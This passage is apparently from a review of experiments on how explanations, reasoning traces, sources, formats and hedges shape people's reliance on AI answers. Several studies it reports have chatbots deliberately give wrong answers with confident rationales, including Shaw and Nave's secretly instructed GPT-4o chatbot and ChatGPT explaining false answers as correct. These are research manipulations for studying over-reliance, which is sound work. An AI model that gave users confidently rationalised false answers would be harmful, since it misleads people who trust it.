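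The researchers had obtained the paragraphs by telling ChatGPT that a given answer was correct and asking why, even when the answer was false. The paragraphs were therefore after-the-fact explanations, not reasoning traces. People don't necessarily notice the difference. In interviews before the main experiment, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations described at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers.

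| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only Theta's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's false answers often matched what participants already believed. Some of the apparent over-reliance in the table is therefore people agreeing with answers that matched their own misconceptions.

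Explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant, so this is at best weak evidence that the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanations also made people more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong.

Sources alone did better, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which cancelled most of the benefit. Perhaps people who had read a plausible paragraph felt less need to look further. People clicked on sources slightly less often when an explanation was present, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

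Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants got the answer right 37.0% of the time if they clicked on a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to poor or invented sources might do harm by making a false answer look well supported.

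Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to the one about Brazil, more than two-thirds of South America's population lives there, but the figures it gave, 213 million out of 430 million, come to about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by accident, in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have caused part of the difference. Still, the 69.7% acceptance rate raises doubts about how closely people read, because each explanation was a single paragraph and spotting the contradiction took no special knowledge.

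Kim and colleagues also came close to measuring engagement. They asked participants whether they would ask Theta a follow-up question and, if so, to write it down. For right answers, the share who wrote one fell from 71.4% without an explanation or sources to 28.2% with an explanation. For wrong answers, it fell from 65.3% to 27.6%. This fits the idea that a coherent rationale satisfies people's wish for an answer and ends their inquiry. However, the drop may also reflect that the natural follow-up to a bare answer is "why?", which an explanation already addresses. More worryingly, people were about as satisfied with explanations of false answers as with explanations of true ones.

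Explanations didn't detectably change how long people took, although they added a paragraph to read. People may have skimmed the paragraph or done less thinking of their own. But those who saw only the answer wrote more follow-up questions, which also took time, so the timings can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Raw traces and arguments for both sides

Palod and colleagues showed people raw reasoning traces. They recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering institutes. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but could rarely solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

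There were five groups of about 25 people. One saw only the answer, while the others also saw one of the following:

- the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, which had produced the answer
- a summary of that trace by another model, in under 250 words
- an after-the-fact argument that the answer was right
- after-the-fact arguments that it was right and that it was wrong

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The paper's own figures allow a test of this. For each group, it gives the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of accepted answers that were right, known as precision. Since each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

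wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted × (1 − precision) / precision

For the trace, this is 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 55%. The same calculation for the other groups gives the following.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Reasoning summary | 65% | 52% | 56% |
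| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Reading the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and acceptance of wrong answers by about 2. A second, slightly different set of figures in the paper shows no rise for wrong answers. On these numbers, people who read the trace were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If traces were persuasive without being informative, acceptance of both should have risen by similar amounts. The one-sided argument fits that description a little better, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points, but the rise for right answers was still nearly three times as large.

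Palod and colleagues also measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% among those who saw the trace. These results contradict the paper's statement that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust. In a footnote, the researchers attribute the high answer-only figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the trace gave people useful information.

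These results are uncertain because each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 points for the 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers, and about 14 points for the 2-point rise for wrong answers. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, grew by 13 points, and its margin would be about 19. The true margins are wider, because each person made eight of the judgements and some people accept most things they read. The experiment therefore can't rule out that traces had no effect on people's ability to judge answers, or that they raised over-reliance by 10 points or more.

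People who saw the arguments for and against accepted about 47% of wrong answers, the lowest rate for any display, and Palod and colleagues recommend this one. The rate was about 8 points lower than with the trace, again with a margin of error of at least 14 points. People who saw the arguments also accepted fewer right answers than those who saw the trace, so they did not make more correct judgements overall.

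Which display is better depends on how often the AI is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If these acceptance rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would judge about 73 answers in 100 correctly with the trace and 66 with arguments on both sides. Showing arguments on both sides might still be preferable where accepting a wrong answer is far worse than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose.

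Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve each problem. When they said they couldn't, 58.9% of their judgements were correct with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, 63.6% were correct with the trace and 80.0% with the answer alone. Some of these subgroups are very small, so the pattern may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the AI's reasoning harmed people's judgements most when they already had good grounds for their own, as happened with the hiring managers. It would also suggest that people can sometimes check an argument they could not have produced.

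Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had invented afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the traces, which had led to the answer. People's feeling that they understand how an AI reached its answer is evidently a poor guide to whether they have seen the reasoning that led to it.

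When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. They judged the answer correctly more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7% against 55.8%). A trace that makes no sense to the reader may be a useful warning. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

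A small study in *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning helped. Twenty volunteers looked at diagrams of networks whose members had rate how much they trust one another, and used the existing ratings to predict how much one member would trust another. They answered 12 questions twice, once unaided and once with step-by-step reasoning from one of three language models. The reasoning improved their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%.

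Unusually, Wang and colleagues hid the model's final answer so that people would read the reasoning carefully. Participants did better than they had with no AI help, but there are several possible explanations. They may have learned how to approach the problem, or they may have inferred the model's answer and copied it, since a worked argument usually makes its conclusion obvious. Seeing each question twice may also have helped. The study shows that a model's reasoning can be useful to novices, but it can't show what reasoning adds for someone who already has the answer.

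### Problem-solving in a live chat

In the experiments with hiring managers, Theta and the exam problems, people read a fixed response and then decided. Fernandes and colleagues instead let 559 people converse freely with a chatbot while solving ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants had to send at least one message per problem and could send more. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved. The researchers promised a bonus of 40 pence for a correct estimate, which gave participants a reason to judge themselves honestly.

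| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The full trace may not have caused the drop of 0.72 problems, which looks like the clearest evidence of harm in any of these experiments. The people who saw the trace also used gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5 and had to press a button for the final answer, and either difference could have lowered their scores.

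GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, did equally well on the chosen problems, so their initial answers were comparable. But people could also ask follow-up questions, and gpt-oss-20b may have handled those worse than GPT-5 did.

The researchers argue that the button should have encouraged people to think first, which would mean the trace did harm in spite of it. That is plausible, though hiding the answer may also have made the AI's help harder to use. About 10% of the group complained that the trace was too long or confusing, or asked the model to shorten it, and one told the chatbot to "dumb it down". The trace's length may well have contributed to the lower scores, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the change of model.

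The same doubt applies to the finding that the full trace led to the greatest overconfidence. People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, so the full-trace group, which scored lowest, overestimated the most. Its self-estimates did not fall with its performance, whatever caused the lower score.

The comparison between the answer alone and the summary is much easier to interpret, because GPT-5 supplied both. Scores differed by only 0.07 problems, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so any harm from the summary was probably less than 0.4 of a problem and any benefit was probably less than 0.3. Yet people who saw summaries trusted the AI more and found the experience considerably more interesting and enjoyable.

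These totals can't show whether reliance changed. The AI was right on half the problems, so if the summary had led people to accept more of the AI's answers, right and wrong equally, the extra successes and mistakes would have cancelled out.

Neither kind of reasoning helped people recognise which of their answers were likely to be wrong. On the 0-to-100 confidence slider, people rated their correct answers only 5 to 7 points higher than their incorrect ones, and this gap did not differ detectably between groups. Their average confidence was above 80%, but they solved between 55% and 62% of the problems.

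Fernandes and colleagues think people overrated themselves because of processing fluency, or how easy the reasoning was to read. Visible reasoning made the chatbot more enjoyable to use, and people who enjoyed it more tended to overestimate their scores by more, even after allowing for how much they trusted the AI. But enjoyment is a rough stand-in for ease of reading, because the questionnaire asked about qualities such as excitement and novelty. The effect through enjoyment was also small, at roughly 0.13 of a problem, and the summary group's overestimate was not significantly larger than the answer-only group's.

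Participants' own accounts give some idea of how engaged they were. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took the chatbot's answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. One person who saw the traces called the chatbot "spot on" and followed its suggestions exactly. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. The researchers did not analyse the answer-only group this way, so it isn't clear whether seeing the reasoning changed how many people mainly took the chatbot's answers.

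People's general claims of diligence deserve some scepticism too. Those who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their thinking while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. This held across the whole sample, so seeing the reasoning didn't cause it.

### How far the results agree

In all four experiments, people who saw reasoning or a one-sided explanation were more willing to accept the AI's answers or said they trusted it more. The effects were mostly modest, and the summary that Palod and colleagues tested barely changed acceptance. None of the experiments found that an explanation that only supported the answer made people more sceptical overall. The displays that seemed to protect people from wrong answers gave them a reason to doubt the answer or a way to check it, such as a counterargument, a visible contradiction or a link to a good source.

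The experiments agree much less on whether the extra acceptance is harmful. Showing an explanation increases the number of correct judgements when

p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) > (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

where p is the AI's accuracy. With the rises that Kim and colleagues measured, an explanation without sources would pay off for any AI that is right more than about 30% of the time. An explanation added to sources would need an AI that is right more than about 57% of the time. Current models clear both thresholds easily on most everyday questions. For a user with little knowledge of the subject, being easier to persuade may therefore improve the average decision, even though it also means accepting more of the AI's mistakes.

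That average combines two opposite effects. In the hiring task, the extra willingness to agree appears to have helped slightly when the participants and the AI had the same information and hurt slightly when the participants knew something the AI didn't. A doctor who has examined the patient or an employee who knows why the last project failed also knows something the AI doesn't. People consult AI in such situations all the time. Chen and colleagues told their participants exactly which fact the AI was missing, but outside the experiment people often aren't told.

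All of these outcomes are either decisions people made within a minute or so of reading the AI's text or estimates they gave at the end of a single session. No one returned a day later to restate the reasons for an answer or to solve a similar problem without the AI, and the researchers didn't ask people whether the conclusions felt like their own. One participant who read the full traces told Fernandes and colleagues that the model "guided me step by step". That person may have learned how to solve such problems or only followed the model through ten of them, and a score from the same session doesn't show which.

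## Experiments that change how the reasoning looks

An interface can show a model's reasoning as a long block of text, a numbered list, a diagram or a few lines that disappear when the answer arrives. The wording can sound confident or hesitant. These differences could affect how readily people accept an answer and how well they find mistakes in it, so researchers have run experiments in which nearly all participants see some reasoning and only its form varies.

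Most of these experiments have no group that saw only the answer, so they can show that one format works better than another, but not whether either is better than showing no reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues did include such a group, comparing a full trace, a summary and no trace.

### How sure the reasoning sounds

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check factual claims with a chatbot's help. Each person saw six answers with step-by-step reasoning, and in three of them the reasoning contained a deliberate mistake. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing the chatbot's confidence in it, some with a sentence expressing doubt, and the rest with neither.

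Sun and colleagues found that people accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a confident sentence, 84% when it ended with a doubtful one and 91% when it had neither. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Changing one sentence from confident to doubtful therefore made at least as much difference as putting a mistake in the argument. The researchers attached each version equally often to sound and flawed reasoning, so the closing sentence gave no indication of whether the reasoning was sound.

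Accepting an answer with flawed reasoning was not always over-reliance. In one example, the chatbot is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly answers that it is not. In the flawed reasoning, it first places Miami in California, then places it on the Atlantic. Someone who rejected the answer because of this error would have been wrong. The 8-point drop in acceptance shows that some people noticed the mistakes, but not that noticing them led to better decisions.

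Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning did. Their experiment can't support that, because every group saw reasoning.

Other evidence suggests that people respond to stated certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received an AI's verdict with an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or no explanation. Their confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7 in all three groups. Average confidence was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

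Expressions of doubt could still be useful if they appeared in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a test of this using an AI partner's messages rather than reasoning traces. When the researchers added hedges only to the wrong messages, acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct messages barely changed. The researchers then placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, and 13 of the 42 hedges landed on correct messages. Acceptance of the wrong messages that were hedged fell by about 16 points, but acceptance of correct messages fell by about 18. Neither change was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the AI's own hedges made people more wary of its messages but no better at telling which ones were wrong.

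Readers seem to respond to expressions of doubt, but the doubts in a raw trace help people judge it only if those doubts appear more often when the model is wrong.

### Pauses and displays of thinking

Sun and colleagues also varied when people saw the reasoning. Acceptance was 89% when it appeared immediately, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when people had to press a button to reveal it. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as that of flawed reasoning. The button is the closest match to ChatGPT's drop-down summary, so this comparison is worth repeating with many more people.

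A display of thinking can change how people see a chatbot even when it contains no argument. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Before each suggestion, one group saw five seconds of "thinking" about being empathetic and supportive, another saw thinking about expertise and reliable evidence, and a third saw no thinking.

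The researchers had GPT-4o write a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions. They then used a separate prompt, the same for all three groups, to generate the advice, so the statement did not influence it.

People who saw the emotionally supportive text rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.7 out of 7 and its empathy at 56 out of 100, compared with 4.0 and 46 in the group that saw no thinking. The text about expertise raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72. Cox and colleagues list competence among the perceptions that changed, and some participants called the expert-sounding chatbot competent in their comments. But the competence ratings, 5.6 with the expertise text and 5.2 with no thinking shown, did not differ significantly.

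The five-second pause may account for some of these effects, because the group without a thinking display didn't have to wait. One participant felt that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". But the pause can't explain why supportive text made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than expert-sounding text did, since both of those groups waited equally long.

All of these results concern participants' impressions. Some participants wrote that the display made them more willing to take the advice, but Cox and colleagues did not measure whether anyone took it. They also could not have measured over-reliance, because they did not score suggestions about sleep or family arguments as right or wrong.

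### Raw traces and tidier versions

Raw traces are unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate reasoning about which events in a person's life overlapped in time. One group of 25 saw raw traces from DeepSeek R1, and the other three groups of 25 saw summaries of those traces, after-the-fact explanations, or short traces that a program had built from the relevant facts.

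| Rating out of 5 | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Program-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the reasoning" | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People rated the raw traces lowest on every measure of interpretability. They also rated them the most mentally demanding, although that difference was statistically significant only against the program-built traces. The differences in effort and frustration were significant against all three alternatives.

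Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text, and three of them learned most from the raw traces.

Participants rated summaries as much easier to understand, but these ratings can't show whether summaries also give people more unjustified confidence, as the theory of processing fluency predicts, because nobody had to decide whether an answer was right. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants did have to decide, and those who read raw traces made at least as many correct judgements as those who read summaries, so a trace can be useful for checking an answer even if it is tiresome to read.

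One response is to rewrite the reasoning for human readers. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a Llama model break its solutions to school maths problems into self-contained steps, each with its goal, its assumptions and a partial result. Users could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. In an online experiment, 37 people used this version and 43 used ordinary step-by-step text. Each person checked four solutions, two of which were wrong, and could send the model corrections.

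People rated the rewritten reasoning as easier to use than ordinary text (6.1 against 5.7 out of 7) and more useful (5.8 against 5.4). They were no better at checking it, judging 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people with ordinary text. Among those who recognised at least one mistake, corrections led to a right answer 36% of the time with the rewritten reasoning and 60% with ordinary text. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant.

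Of the 37 people with rewritten reasoning, 13 (35%) recognised a mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 people (56%) with ordinary text. The difference is 21 percentage points, with a margin of error of about the same size. The rewriting may therefore have made mistakes harder to notice, and it is unlikely to have made them much easier to notice.

Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits. Making each step self-contained meant repeating information, and the model's output was about three times as long as the ordinary version, though some of that was hidden formatting. For the ratings, but not the behaviour, Schröppel tested only for improvement, which made a positive result easier to get.

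### Finding a planted mistake

Lim and colleagues tested whether people could notice and locate errors in solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats. They altered a calculation or a premise in some of the solutions and left the rest correct. At the end, they asked the 50 participants which format had been most helpful for evaluating AI outputs, and five saw no difference between the formats.

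| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Found the faulty step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 13 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| A series of subproblems | 11 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| A general template, then its application | 7 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |
| A direct answer | 3 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
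| The majority answer from several attempts | 0 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |

The third column counts only cases where a solution contained an error and the participant pointed to a particular step. A false alarm means the participant judged a correct solution faulty or could not say whether it was.

Participants noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the faulty solutions, whatever the format. This is far better than people did in the experiments where they had to accept or reject a single answer, and the procedure probably explains much of the difference. Each participant saw the same problem solved in all six formats, with errors in only some of them. After seeing one or two correct versions, they could spot a faulty one by comparing it with those, which ordinary users can rarely do.

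Formats differed more in how well people found the faulty step. Lim and colleagues conclude that plain steps support this better than the plans and subproblems that people preferred. The evidence is fairly good for plans. With plain steps, 21 of 22 responses identified the faulty step correctly, compared with 12 of 21 with plans. If each response is treated as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Plans may make a mistake harder to locate because it could plausibly be in either the line that set up the calculation or the line that carried it out.

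The case against subproblems is much weaker. People found the faulty step almost as often with subproblems as with plain text, and false alarms differed by only three responses. The preference for structure is not overwhelming either, since plans got only two more votes than plain steps. Participants' preferences differed most clearly from their performance when they chose the format that best helped them evaluate a solution critically. Subproblems got 16 votes and plain steps got 6, although people checked solutions at least as well with plain steps.

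Participants who picked the faulty step correctly identified the type of error in only 43 of 109 cases. They also disagreed about which step mattered most to the answer. Their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even people who can see that an argument has gone wrong may not understand well how it works.

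Participants also rated how likely they would be to verify each response before a real decision, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (not at all). They were most inclined to verify the direct answer, rated 1.84, compared with 2.44 for plain steps and 2.64 for plans. All of these answers were correct and participants were only stating an intention, but this fits the worry that visible reasoning makes people feel less need to check.

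### Diagrams, colours and one step at a time

Structure helped much more in the experiment reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Each of 125 undergraduates received ten solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The others saw the same reasoning as highlighted steps, as lines resembling computer code, or as a diagram that linked each quantity to the next. These three versions also summarised the problem, used matching colours for each quantity, and let people move through the reasoning at their own pace.

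| | Ordinary text | Highlighted steps | Code-like lines | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step found | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |

The first row is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. Someone who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group did, so a format that only made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. The second row is stronger evidence, since people can't identify the faulty step through suspicion alone. People who used the diagram scored 19 points higher on this measure than those who read ordinary text, and they were no slower.

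Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning, but Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so Lim's formats differed in content as well as layout. That could explain why structure helped in one experiment and not the other. Separating the steps and making each number easy to trace back to the question probably helps people check the reasoning. Adding a plan or a template gives them more to read and may not make any step easier to verify.

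Schröppel also separated the steps, on problems from the same collection, but found no such gain. Besides the extra length, the studies also differed in the mistakes they used. Zhou and colleagues used errors that researchers had inserted, while Schröppel used the model's own mistakes, on a set of problems where it was right about 95% of the time. A mistake that remains in a good model's own working may be harder to see than one inserted into a correct solution, so formats that help people find planted errors still need testing on real ones.

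Coloured highlights can also mislead readers. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models highlight the facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. With highlights, people checked answers about 25% faster and were better at recognising right ones. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to convince them that it was right. Readers may see that the model used a fact from the question and assume that it used the fact correctly.

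Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also had colours, yet they found more mistakes. They were looking for a faulty step in every solution, and there usually was one. Someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer may take the colours as reassurance.

### What people like and what helps them check

Developers can collect ratings much more easily than they can measure how well people catch errors, so it matters whether ratings are a good substitute. Sometimes they are, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where the diagram received the highest ratings for satisfaction and for helping people understand, and its users also found the most mistakes.

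In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred whichever format made their trust in the AI less accurate. The researchers generated a map of the argument for each answer and showed it to 204 people as either text or an interactive diagram. On verbal reasoning questions, people's trust matched the AI's correctness better when they used the diagram, especially if the question was hard, but they found it more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual reasoning questions, the diagram made their trust less accurate, yet they found it more engaging and helpful.

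One possible reason is that ratings partly reflect how easy the reasoning was to take in, while catching a mistake can take slow, irritating work. If so, ratings should be most misleading when a format makes reasoning easier to read without making errors easier to see. The diagram of a maths problem made the reasoning easier to read and its errors easier to see, because it showed where each number came from.

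Researchers often evaluate new displays mainly by asking users for their opinions. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that marks suspected errors in long reasoning traces. Sixteen users rated it 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate faulty steps, but the study did not compare it with plain text. In a separate technical test, the tool caught about 80% of the errors. Only about 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong, so a user who trusted every flag would have rejected more correct steps than faulty ones.

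Measuring performance doesn't help much if the task is too easy. *ReTrace* (2025) compared raw traces with two visual layouts, and people judged 17 of 18, 16 of 18 and 17 of 18 answers correctly. Several participants said the layouts made them more confident or more certain they had understood. Scores on the raw traces were already so high that the layouts had almost no room to improve them, so the experiment could hardly show whether the extra confidence was justified.

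A company that chose its display by user satisfaction would have chosen correctly for Zhou and colleagues' maths problems but wrongly for both kinds of question in *Graphionale*. It could not have used the ratings alone to tell when its choice was wrong.

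## Experiments that plant wrong answers

Participants in the experiments on format had to look at what the AI produced, but ordinary users choose whether to consult it. Some researchers give participants the same choice. They provide an optional assistant for a set of questions and secretly make it wrong on a random selection of them. Participants can't tell in advance which questions those are, so they should ask for help about as often on those as on the others. If they then do better where the assistant was right, its answers caused the difference. A larger difference means that people's accuracy follows the AI's more closely.

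Shaw and Nave tested their idea of cognitive surrender this way, in three experiments with 1,372 people in total.

### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

The experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but that would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

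Many people have seen the bat-and-ball puzzle before, so Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles. Each appeared beside a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which participants were free to use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale either way. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, a chatbot instructed to give the wrong answer would have confidently said 10 cents.

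### What the wrong answers changed

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 who had one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

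The 79.8% figure overstates the harm. The planted answer was the mistake that many people make unaided, so some of those who followed it would have been wrong anyway. We can estimate how many by assuming that the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't use it. Study 2 supports that assumption, because people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without it.

All of the 14.3-point drop, from 45.8% to 31.5%, must then come from the 52.8% of cases in which people consulted a faulty chatbot. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives about 27 additional errors for every 100 wrong answers people received. They followed about 80 of those 100 answers, and in roughly 53 of those 80 cases they would have got the puzzle wrong without help. By the same method, every 100 right answers people received led to about 46 additional correct solutions.

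### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which they had to solve alone. About half had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut accuracy on the unaided puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the limit used the chatbot slightly less often (49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%), although Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to increase reliance on the chatbot.

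Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. With the time limit, they solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. A good assistant could therefore help a hurried person a lot, while a bad one could do somewhat less harm because the person's accuracy was already low.

In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

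| | Study 1 | Study 3, no pay or feedback | Study 3, pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the chatbot was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers followed, when consulted | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they got pay and feedback, compared with 20.0% when they didn't. They also followed slightly more of its right answers. Shaw and Nave conclude that motivation and feedback reduce surrender but don't eliminate it.

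The first row of the table shows that pay and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with solving alone, wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 18.7 points with pay and feedback and by 11.7 points without. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so the difference between those losses could be due to chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the loss. People given pay and feedback may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they worked harder and more of them knew the right one.

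Participants in Study 3 also rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82.2% with the chatbot available and 77.5% without it, and did not differ detectably between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong.

### Who followed the wrong answers

Across the three studies, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with about four times the odds of following the mistake rather than correcting it. The same increase in need for cognition, how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, was associated with roughly half the odds. People who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had odds almost two-thirds lower.

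These traits did not necessarily cause the behaviour. Participants rated their trust in AI after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected the rating. Fluid intelligence helps people solve such puzzles themselves, and someone who already knows that the ball costs 5 cents can reject 10 cents without being suspicious of AI. In Study 1, people who enjoyed thinking used the chatbot less, but they were not detectably better at rejecting its mistakes when they did use it.

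Knowledge of the subject seems to matter too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without explaining it, the tutors were still wrong 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the crowd workers. Experiments that recruit from the general public may therefore overstate how often experts follow an AI in their own field.

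### Surrender or a reasonable bet

Participants had little reason to expect the chatbot to get half of the short puzzles wrong. Someone who solves fewer than half of them alone and believes the chatbot gets 90% right has good reason to follow it, and Shaw and Nave accept that such reliance can be rational.

Averaged over equal numbers of right and wrong chatbot answers, people with the chatbot in Study 1 solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for people without it. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 14.3 points when it was wrong. At those rates, access would raise accuracy overall as long as the chatbot was right more than 14.3 / (14.3 + 25.2), or about 36%, of the time. With the pay and feedback of Study 3, the threshold rises to about 53%, because people who can solve more puzzles themselves have more correct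 answers to lose when the chatbot is wrong.

These puzzles are unusually easy to check. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 takes a few seconds and exposes the mistake. But before Study 3 there was no bonus for being right, so people may not have thought even a quick check was worth the effort. They did examine the AI's answers at least a little, since in Study 1 they rejected 20.2% of the wrong ones and only 7.3% of the right ones. The experiments establish that people's accuracy follows the AI's, but not that people stopped thinking, since some may have considered the rationale and found it convincing.

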